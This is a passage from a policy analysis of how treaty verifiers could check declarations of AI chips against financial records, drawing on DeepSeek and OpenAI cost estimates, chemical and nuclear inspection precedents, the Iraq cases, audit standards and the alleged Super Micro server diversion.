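The method works best for detecting large gaps, such as when a company declares only a third of its chips or omits a major site. It can't be used to enforce a limit of 16 H100s inside a company that owns thousands, because the uncertainty in the estimate of its other chips is far larger than 16. But a single $500,000 payment could stand out at a small organisation with no other reason to buy AI hardware.

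Finance staff can estimate the number of chips much more accurately than outsiders because they can see the price on the invoice. A procurement officer who knows that every chip cost $31,000 can tell that the company's $310 million bought 10,000 chips, not 8,000. The price range matters mainly to people who know the total spent but have no invoices, such as a regulator, a journalist, a foreign government or an employee who can see only the ledger.

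### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

The best-known attempt to infer a developer's hardware from its costs concerned the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, gave the cost of training the V3 model as $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took it for the full cost of building the model. After DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025.

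Sceptics replied that DeepSeek must have far more hardware than $5.6 million could buy. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said it had about 50,000 H100s. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis (2025), also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. But SemiAnalysis thought that only about 10,000 were H100s, another 10,000 were H800s, and the rest were H20s, a Chinese-market chip with about 15% of the H100's speed. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion.

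These figures are compatible because DeepSeek gave the cost of one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of a fleet. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to use 2.788 million chip-hours. A fleet of 50,000 equally fast chips could do the same work in about 56 hours. The cost of the run is therefore very weak evidence of how many chips the company had. Under a treaty, a developer could report such a run truthfully and still hide most of its hardware.

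The formulas work better on the training run itself. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100. At 40% of that speed, the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure Scher and colleagues cite for R1.

If SemiAnalysis was right about the mix of H20s and other chips, the 50,000 chips had the speed of only about 25,000 H100s, so Wang's description would have overstated the fleet's computing power by a factor of two. But SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside, and DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's purchase orders and asset registers would be much better evidence of what they had bought.

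### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so its compute can be estimated from its cloud bill. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the 2025 bill would pay for about 930,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year. But OpenAI was expanding fast, so it must have had fewer than that in January and more in December. Epoch AI therefore estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by rental prices at the time, which gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

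Epoch AI could test this figure because OpenAI had also disclosed the electrical power of its computing capacity, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100-equivalents by assuming that the chips added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. The result was only 6% higher than the spending estimate. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions. The agreement for 2025 is encouraging, but Epoch AI had no count of OpenAI's chips to compare with either result.

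Even the preferred estimate has a 90% range of roughly 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. That range is about 940,000 wide, which is more than the whole fleet of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that fleet at 615,000. If OpenAI had to declare its compute, outsiders using these methods could miss an omission of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

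Anthropic's spending and capacity figures agree less well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI lists several innocent explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips, and those chips may do less work per watt. The two figures may also use different accounting methods. Epoch AI is also cautious about the memo because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

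More recent spending is larger and just as hard to convert into a chip count. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic had spent all of it renting chips at $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-hour, it would have run between 1.8 and 3 million H100-equivalents throughout the quarter.

### How many chips there are

Researchers can also apply the method to sellers. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2025. Epoch AI divides such revenue among chip generations and uses estimated prices to work out how many of each Nvidia sold. It then assigns the chips to buyers using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers and analysts' estimates, and checks the results against capital expenditure. For example, analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre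 revenue in 2024 to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited a count of 20.2 million AI chips that comes from this work. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million of these to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of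 this, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Smuggled chips may make up part of the remainder. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. The sellers' revenue includes sales of these chips, so the world total includes them even though their final owners are unknown.

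The breakdown by owner covers purchases up to the end of 2025, and the world total has grown much larger since. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. In October, Epoch AI published a newer count that uses customs records to estimate where chips went. By that count, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The count based on sales had given Chinese companies just over 5%, but it left out smuggled chips and measured ownership instead of location.

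A verifier could add up every member's declarations and compare the sum with a world total of this kind. A shortfall would suggest that someone had left chips out, but it wouldn't show who. It would also have to be large, because a small one could come from an error in the world total. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is as large as the entire quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. The chip makers' sales ledgers would give a verifier a much more reliable total, because they record the quantities that Epoch AI has to infer from revenue.

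## When a mismatch points to a false declaration

A mismatch is any difference between a declaration and a record that should agree with it. It may come from a lie, a mistake, or a difference in what the two documents cover. Suppose a procurement officer at the company that declares 8,000 chips finds invoices for 10,000. To conclude that the company falsified its declaration, an investigator needs four premises:

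1. The invoices are authentic.
2. They cover the same chips and the same period as the declaration.
3. No innocent cause explains the other 2,000 chips.
4. Whoever made the declaration knew it was untrue.

An innocent cause here means one that leaves the declaration correct, such as the company having already sold the 2,000 chips. An honest mistake makes the declaration wrong but not falsified, so the argument also needs the premise about knowledge.

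### Objections to the premises

A rival company or a hostile government might forge an invoice to provoke an inspection. Several states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, documents that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency compared their form, contents and signatures with those of letters from Niger's government, and in March 2003 the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* reported that the documents were not authentic.

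The usual way to check a suspected forgery is to look for the counterpart record, because someone who forges a server maker's invoice cannot easily add the sale to the server maker's own ledger or the payment to a bank's. But even an authentic invoice can be wrong, for example if a clerk typed 250 servers instead of 25.

The declaration and the invoices may also differ because they cover different places and periods. A treaty register would list one state's clusters on a particular date, whereas a company's accounts cover a financial year and all the group's subsidiaries worldwide. The invoices could therefore include 2,000 chips that the company installed in another country and that country declared. An investigator can usually reconcile the two documents by restating both for the same company, country, date and unit, then explaining any remaining difference. This is much easier when both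 documents contain serial numbers. If the only record is a dollar total, the uncertainty about chip prices may be larger than the difference the investigator is trying to explain.

Nobody can rule out every possible innocent cause of a mismatch, and a dishonest company can keep inventing new ones. But most innocent causes leave records. If the company sold 2,000 chips, there should be a buyer, a payment and a delivery note. An investigator can ask for these and doubt the explanation if the company can't produce them. This test is less fair to a company that keeps poor records or has promised its customers secrecy, because it may be unable to support a true explanation.

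Knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish, because invoices record goods and money, not what anyone believed. The lawyer who signed the declaration may have copied a figure from an engineer who had never heard of the second data hall. A government may pass on a company's false figure in good faith. Some records do bear on knowledge, such as a purchase order approved by the executive who signed the declaration, or an email that gave the signatory the higher number.

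The investigator can also show the company the invoices and see how it responds. An honest company would normally correct its declaration, but a dishonest one might do the same if it could no longer explain the mismatch. Syria amended its initial declaration of chemical weapons 20 times. The annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW (2025), lists among the additions a production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024 the organisation's staff still could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete, and 19 of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014 remained open.

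A treaty could treat undeclared chips as a breach whether or not anyone lied. The verifier would then mainly need to find the chips. Whether the declarer knew about them would matter more when members decide on a penalty or on how far to trust the rest of the declaration.

### Innocent causes for AI chips

The causes in this table are inferences from the way companies buy and hold hardware.

| Cause | How it produces a mismatch | Records that would support it | Reason to doubt it |
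|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery timing | The company pays before the chips arrive | A later goods receipt and a higher count in the next declaration | The next declaration omits the chips too |
| Spare parts | The company stores replacements, and the treaty counts only installed chips | Warehouse records, repair history | The company has far more spares than failures |
| Resale | The company sells chips it no longer needs | Sales invoice, payment, the buyer's declaration | The buyer has no trace of the chips |
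| Chips held for customers | The company buys or houses servers that its customers must declare | Hosting contracts, the customers' asset registers | No customer has declared them |
| Different definitions | The invoices include chips that the treaty does not cover | Part numbers and specifications | The part numbers belong to covered chips |

The size of the difference rules out some explanations. A company that kept one spare for every 50 chips would have 160 spares for its 8,000 chips, far fewer than 2,000. A treaty modelled on the draft by Scher and colleagues would probably count spares anyway, since that draft counts even broken chips.

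A difference in units could explain the whole gap. If each of the 10,000 chips on the invoices had 80% of an H100's speed, the declaration of 8,000 H100-equivalents would be correct. More often, the gap would have several causes. The company might say that 1,200 chips had not arrived, that it had sold 640 and that 160 were spares. These explanations account for all 2,000 chips, but an investigator would still have to check each one, because a company hiding 1,200 chips could give two true explanations and one false one.

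### How often honest declarations disagree

A mismatch is more alarming when mismatches are rare among honest declarers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare each year how much of certain chemicals they exported to and imported from one another, and the OPCW compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses but that could also help to make weapons.

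States' declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Of these, 807 were above the quantity that states must declare, and 567 of the 807 (70%) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 states. OPCW does not report how many discrepancies were deliberate, so the 70% may include some that were, but it is very unlikely that most of the 89 states were hiding chemicals. In their 200 inspections of chemical facilities in 2024, OPCW inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the organisation's term for doubts about compliance, although in 108 of them they recommended that the state add information to its declarations.

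These discrepancies are also large, because the OPCW ignores any below a set quantity, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains how they arise. Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes. Officials type the wrong number, confuse kilograms with tonnes, or write 1,500 to mean one and a half because their country uses a decimal comma. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a discrepancy in both years. States also apply different rules on how dilute a mixture must be before they can leave it out, name a country that the goods only passed through, or fail to notice goods in a free port.

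In one of the guidance's examples, a state declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a chemical, and its trading partner declares that it imported 20. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap falls from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW stops treating it as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. A state can also reply that it checked its figures and found no error, which confirms its declaration, but the difference remains.

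Several of these causes have close equivalents for chips. A server delivered just after the declaration date creates the same problem as a December shipment, and a clerk who confuses two chip models resembles an official who confuses two chemicals. The OPCW separates causes that require a state to amend its declaration, such as drafting errors, from those that do not, such as December shipments. A treaty on AI would need the same distinction, because only the first kind means that the declaration was wrong.

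States' figures agree much better for Schedule 1, which contains the warfare agents and their closest ingredients. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and in 28 cases both sides had notified and declared the transfer. The mismatch rate was therefore about 3%, though from very few transfers. Agreement is probably better because states notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer individually, whereas for the other schedules they add up a year's trade by many companies. A chip register with serial numbers and advance notice of every move would resemble the Schedule 1 system, while a comparison of total spending with total chips would be much more like the annual trade figures.

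Nuclear accountants expect differences as a matter of course. They calculate "material unaccounted for" at a plant over a fixed period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

At a plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder, the recorded and measured amounts almost never match exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the inside of pipes. In 1996 the US Department of Energy put the cumulative difference in its plutonium accounts for 1944 to 1994 at 2.8 tonnes, about 2.5% of the 111.4 tonnes it had acquired. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so 2.8 tonnes is enough for about 350. The accounts alone cannot show whether anyone took any of that plutonium.

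Inspectors therefore ask whether the material unaccounted for is more than measurement error could plausibly produce. The same test suits estimates of chips from spending, where the error comes from uncertainty about the price. It is less suitable when the verifier has serial numbers. Chips are separate objects, like sealed fuel rods, and an accurate count should leave no difference, so even a few missing serial numbers would need an explanation.

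### A worked probability

Bayes' theorem combines the frequency of false declarations with the frequency of mismatches in false and honest ones. Suppose 5% of declarers falsify, and a large mismatch appears in 80% of false declarations and 10% of honest ones. These figures are assumptions, since there are no compute declarations to measure them from.

Among 1,000 declarers, 50 falsify and 40 of those show a mismatch. The other 950 are honest, but 95 of them show a mismatch too. The chance that a declarer with a mismatch has falsified its declaration is therefore:

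40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

So a mismatch makes falsification about six times as likely as before, but most declarers with a mismatch are still honest. A mismatch therefore justifies asking questions but is weak grounds for an accusation.

Now suppose the verifier checks a second, independent record for each of these 135 declarers, and that it has the same mismatch rates. Of the 40 falsifiers, 32 show another mismatch. Of the 95 honest declarers, 9.5 do on average. The probability becomes:

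32 ÷ (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77%

Different assumptions can change these results a great deal. Each row of the following table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | After one mismatch | After two independent mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 30% | 77% |
| 1% of declarers falsify | 7% | 39% |
| 20% of declarers falsify | 67% | 94% |
| 70% of honest declarations show a mismatch | 6% | 6% |
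| 1% of honest declarations show a mismatch | 81% | nearly 100% |

A single mismatch would be strong evidence of a false declaration if honest chip declarations disagreed with the records in only 1% of cases, but almost worthless if they disagreed as often as chemical trade declarations disagree with each other. Better records would therefore help the verifier more than a larger number of poor ones.

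Investigating innocent causes has a similar effect. Suppose inquiries explained four-fifths of the honest declarers' mismatches in the original example and none of the falsifiers'. That would leave 19 honest declarers and 40 falsifiers, raising the probability that an unexplained mismatch points to a false declaration from 30% to 68% without any new records. In practice, inquiries would also clear a few skilled falsifiers, so the improvement would be smaller.

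Finding no mismatch is reassuring only if falsifiers usually produce one. In the example, a declarer with no mismatch has about a 1% chance of having falsified. But if only 20% of falsifiers showed a mismatch because they kept their undeclared chips out of the checked records, the chance would be 4.5%, barely below the original 5%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

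### Two records from one ledger

The 77% figure depends on mismatches in the two records being independent among honest declarers and, separately, among falsifiers. For example, an honest declarer with a mismatch in the first record must be no more likely than any other honest declarer to have one in the second.

Records drawn from the same ledger fail this test. Suppose an accountant enters $80 million of building work in the account for servers. The asset register, depreciation charge and balance sheet will all overstate servers because they use the same entry. An investigator who finds the error in all three has found only one mismatch. In the example, all 95 honest declarers and all 40 falsifiers would show the second mismatch along with the first, so the probability of falsification would stay at 30%.

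Many pairs of records are only partly independent. Different companies keep the purchase order and the supplier's invoice, but the supplier wrote the invoice from the order, so an error in the order can appear in both. Suppose that, among cases with the first mismatch, the second appears in half of the honest ones and 90% of the false ones. The probability then rises to 43% instead of 77%.

A lender's list of serial numbers and a utility's meter readings are a better pair of sources, because different people produce them by looking at different things. But mismatches in records kept by separate organisations can still share an innocent cause. For example, a data-centre company that houses customers' servers will have a larger electricity bill and more deliveries than its own chips would explain. Before counting two mismatches as separate evidence, an investigator should ask whether one innocent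 fact could explain both.

### Iraq's growth medium

United Nations inspectors used an argument of this kind against Iraq in 1995. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons, only a ten-person military research programme that had produced ten papers.

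The evidence against this was Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. UNSCOM's April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995) stated that an Iraqi government purchasing division had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, the 1988 imports would have lasted 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kilograms before the guarantee expired.

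Several of the usual objections did not apply. Iraq acknowledged the purchase, so nobody had to prove that the supplier's records were authentic. The import and hospital-use figures described the same kind of material, and the hospital-use figure covered the year of the purchase. That left Iraq's innocent explanation that officials had made a one-off mistake about quantity and packaging.

The inspectors tested that explanation against other records. Hospital laboratories normally receive medium in packages of up to 1 kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, but the imports had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The imports also did not include the types that hospitals used most. UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a one-off mistake hard to believe. The health ministry had also kept buying small quantities through its own import division, including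 kilograms of two media only months after the other division had imported 2¼ tons of the same ones.

Iraq could account for only about 22 of the 39 tons. It said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork. According to Iraq, no hospital in a region without riots had received any. Iraq had not replaced the lost medium, though it still had plenty in store. It first produced documents showing that a health ministry store had received the medium, then later admitted that it had "recreated" them. Fabricated paperwork is much better evidence than a large purchase that a state knew its declaration was false.

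In June 1995, UNSCOM concluded in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials and used at least some of them to make biological agents, but it still did not claim to have proved this. Other governments had by then sent further documents that supported the conclusion.

On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme, including the production of agents in bulk, but denied having put them into weapons. On 17 August it admitted that too, and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) gives the quantities that Iraq then declared:

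| Agent | Concentrated agent produced | Amount put into munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | at least 19,000 litres | nearly 10,000 litres |
| Anthrax | 8,500 litres | about 6,500 litres |
| Aflatoxin | 2,200 litres | 1,580 litres |

The inference from the purchases was therefore correct, but other factors also contributed to the admissions. The United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) says that the evidence UNSCOM put to Iraq included information from former suppliers, and that Iraq made its July admission under pressure from the commission. Iraq was also trying to get sanctions lifted. The August admission came ten days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. Without these pressures, Iraq might have kept denying the programme for much longer.

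The mismatch was good evidence that Iraq had a hidden programme but poor evidence of its size, and Iraq's admissions did not settle the quantities. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July figures for agent production and medium use to account for the missing medium. UNSCOM believed that Iraq might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it had declared, according to an American intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*. In January 1999 the commission still could not draw up a balance for the biological programme, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999).

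Two other false declarations that came to light in 1995 are closer to the case of AI chips. In one, Iraq had said that its declaration of purchases for its main chemical weapons establishment was complete, but UNSCOM obtained procurement and financing records that showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases. This case is the closest of these to a finance insider's evidence, because the inspectors compared a declaration with the buyer's own records.

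The other concerned missiles. Iraq had declared that it destroyed 89, but analysis by United Nations experts and Iraq's own admissions later showed that it had destroyed only 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines. A false claim to have scrapped AI chips would work the same way, and an investigator who looked only for purchases missing from the declaration would not notice it.

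### The aluminium tubes

A few years later, another set of Iraqi purchases led most American intelligence agencies to a false conclusion. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) recounts that Iraq tried to acquire more than 100,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. President George W. Bush and senior officials described them as key components for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. According to an official *Case Study* of the intelligence on Iraq, the agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a bomb by the end of the decade.

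The attempted purchases were real, and the evidence for them did not depend on forged papers. But the tubes could serve another purpose, and Iraq said they were for rockets. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the 81-millimetre tubes for anything else.

The agency reached this conclusion partly from the same kind of records that can expose a false declaration. Iraq gave it procurement records, design documents, committee minutes and samples. These showed that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances (the permitted variation in the tubes' dimensions) before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Several committees later changed the specifications as the project struggled, which gave an ordinary explanation for the changes in the tolerances. The agency also judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use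 the tubes in centrifuges.

The agencies erred by dismissing an innocent explanation that they had not ruled out. "Innocent" here means only that the tubes were not for nuclear weapons, since United Nations sanctions still prohibited the purchase. An official commission later blamed a failure to do proper technical analysis informed by thorough knowledge of the relevant weapons technology (reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, 2005). It also found that the judgment about the nuclear programme had rested mainly on the tubes.

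Iraq's secrecy made the nuclear explanation look stronger than it was. According to a book passage published by National Review, Iraq tried to buy 60,000 tubes secretly in early 2001, and after they were seized, its agent claimed they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. That was apparently a lie, but Iraq had to hide the purchase from sanctions officials whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so it was about equally likely to lie in either case. As in the Bayesian example, the lie should therefore barely change the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges.

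The same could happen with AI chips. A company might disguise a purchase to evade export controls, avoid tax or hide its plans from a competitor, without intending to deceive a treaty's verifier. A false name on an invoice would then be evidence that the company meant to hide something, but not of what it meant to hide or from whom.

The two Iraqi cases were harder than a simple chip count in one respect, because investigators had to infer what the goods were for. Iraq admitted buying the growth medium and said openly that it wanted the tubes for rockets. If a treaty requires a company to declare every chip, 2,000 undeclared chips in its data hall contradict the declaration whatever the company does with them. An accusation that a declared cluster has secretly trained a banned model is much more like the tubes case, because buying the chips is consistent with both permitted and forbidden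 uses.

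## What financial audits check and what they leave out

An ordinary audit is unlikely to expose a false compute declaration, even though external auditors handle many of the invoices and asset registers that could contradict it. Auditors compare a company's accounts with its transactions and property, and they usually have no reason to look at its declaration.

### What the auditor gives an opinion on

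Auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. For large American listed companies, they also give an opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting. Neither opinion covers a compute declaration, because financial statements do not report the number of chips, their locations or the FLOP they have performed.

An auditor might still come across the declaration. If the company published its chip count in its annual report, the auditor would have to read it and consider whether it conflicted with the accounts, but would give no opinion on it. International auditing standards also require auditors to ask managers whether the company is obeying laws that carry material penalties, and to inspect its letters from the relevant regulators. If a treaty carried heavy fines, the auditor might therefore learn that the verifier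 was asking about missing chips, but only if the verifier already suspected something.

How much the auditor could find also depends on whether the company lied only to the verifier or also in its books. Suppose the company that declared 8,000 chips entered all 10,000 in its asset register at the right cost. Its accounts are then accurate, and the auditor can properly approve them. The audit file may even list all 10,000 serial numbers, but the auditor doesn't notice the lie because they don't know the company declared fewer chips to the verifier. Evidence of the lie still survives in records that the outside auditor has partly tested.

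Now suppose the company kept the other 2,000 chips out of its server accounts too. It paid $62 million for them, and it has to record that money somewhere, perhaps as building work. The accounts are now wrong, so the auditor might find the error in the course of ordinary work. Auditors often sample by value, which means choosing individual dollars at random and examining the invoice behind each one. If the company spread the $62 million over many invoices in a $10 billion building account, and the auditor drew 60 dollars from that account, the chance of drawing at least one of the false entries would be:

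1 − (1 − 62 ÷ 10,000)^60 ≈ 31%

The auditor would then have to notice that the invoice was for servers. An auditor who did might still assume the entry was a clerk's mistake and ask the company only to move the sum to the right account.

Falsifying the books as well as the declaration is riskier for a company than falsifying the declaration alone, because it adds an offence under company or securities law and gives the auditor something to find. A company whose finance staff never see the declaration has little need to take that risk. Companies therefore seem more likely to keep accurate books and falsify only the declaration, at least when they are deceiving their own government.

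### Existence and completeness

Auditors break a set of accounts into separate claims, called assertions, and test each one. The assertions listed in the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, include existence and completeness. Existence means that an asset in the accounts existed on the date of the accounts. Completeness means that the accounts include everything they should.

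An auditor tests existence by picking lines from the asset register and looking for the servers they describe. The auditor tests completeness by starting with a delivery note, a payment or a machine in the data hall and checking whether the register includes it. As the PCAOB points out in its standard on sampling, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If a company has left 2,000 of its 10,000 chips out of the register, the auditor could find all 8,000 listed chips without learning that the others exist.

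Audits of assets usually concentrate on whether the recorded assets exist. Auditors are not told to ignore assets missing from the records, but the standards require the most work where a material misstatement is most likely, and for assets that usually means overstatement. Managers who want to impress shareholders or borrow more money have reason to record property that does not exist or to overvalue worn-out equipment. They seldom gain by hiding property from shareholders or lenders. A treaty violator would instead want to understate how many chips it has.

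Double-entry bookkeeping partly makes up for this. If a company pays for a server but does not record it as one, it has to enter the cost in some other asset or expense account. That account is then too high, and the auditor's tests for overstatement may turn up the server invoice. The tests will not find the server if another company or a government department paid for it, because then neither the payment nor the server is in the company's books.

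Auditors look for omissions mainly in debts, which companies tend to understate. They examine payments made in the weeks after the year-end to check whether the company already owed the money at year-end. Someone looking for undeclared chips could similarly work back from delivery notes and electricity bills. Internal auditors could already do this, since they are not limited to the published accounts.

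Auditors look hardest for assets that are recorded but don't exist, so an audited register is better evidence that a company has the chips it lists than that it has no others. If the register lists 10,000 chips and the declaration lists 8,000, the company will struggle to argue that the register is inflated. If both list 8,000, the audit adds little reassurance that the company has no more.

### Materiality

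Auditors plan their work to find material errors, meaning those large enough to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts, rather than every error. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 billion, the threshold would be $5 billion, enough to buy 125,000 H100 chips at $40,000 each. A training run on that many H100s at 40% utilisation would exceed the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in less than six hours.

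Auditors also use figures lower than the main threshold, because several small errors can add up to a large one. They typically plan their tests around 50% to 75% of the threshold, and they list the errors they find unless an error is clearly trivial, which often means below about 5% of the threshold. Even the 5% figure is far above the cost of a small cluster.

| Amount | Dollars | Chips at $40,000 each |
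|---|---|---|
| Main threshold, at 5% of a $100 billion profit | $5 billion | 125,000 |
| Planning figure, at 75% of the main threshold | $3.75 billion | 93,750 |
| Level below which errors are trivial, at 5% of the main threshold | $250 million | 6,250 |
| A cluster of 16 chips | $640,000 | 16 |

Microsoft reported a pre-tax profit of about $123.6 billion for the year to June 2025. Five percent of that is $6.2 billion, enough to buy about 155,000 chips. American auditors do not normally publish the threshold they used, so the actual threshold may have been lower.

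Materiality is much less of an obstacle at smaller companies. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the rule gives a threshold of $10 million, or 250 chips. Many AI developers make losses, so their auditors would normally use a percentage of something else, such as revenue. At 1% of revenue, a developer with sales of $20 billion would have a threshold of $200 million, or 5,000 chips. Many countries also require separate audits of large subsidiaries. A subsidiary that owned a single data hall would have a much lower threshold than the whole group.

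In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted 5% as a starting point for judging whether a misstatement is material, but told companies and auditors not to rely on any percentage alone. A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, affects the company's compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction. The last two could apply to a company that disguised server purchases to hide a treaty breach. The staff added that managers who deliberately make false entries may break the law requiring companies to keep accurate books, even when the amounts are immaterial.

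This gives an auditor who finds a disguised $640,000 purchase good reason to take it seriously. But auditors design their samples around the numerical thresholds, so they may not find it. The bulletin also applies only to misstatements in the accounts, so it does not cover a false compute declaration by a company with accurate books.

### Counting servers and the Super Micro case

Counting the machines might avoid many of these difficulties. Auditors normally have to attend a company's count of the goods it holds for sale, if these are material, but the standards have no equivalent rule for equipment the company uses itself. To check servers in a data hall, an auditor may visit or rely on contracts and invoices. A visit is usually the better test, but the alleged smuggling of Super Micro's servers suggests how people could deceive an auditor who visits.

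In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker, with conspiring to send AI servers to China without export licences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It also alleges that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, and that servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

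Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. Some of the replicas stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of them for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the inspection to December 2025. Before it, Sun and another broker allegedly removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one of the defendants also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

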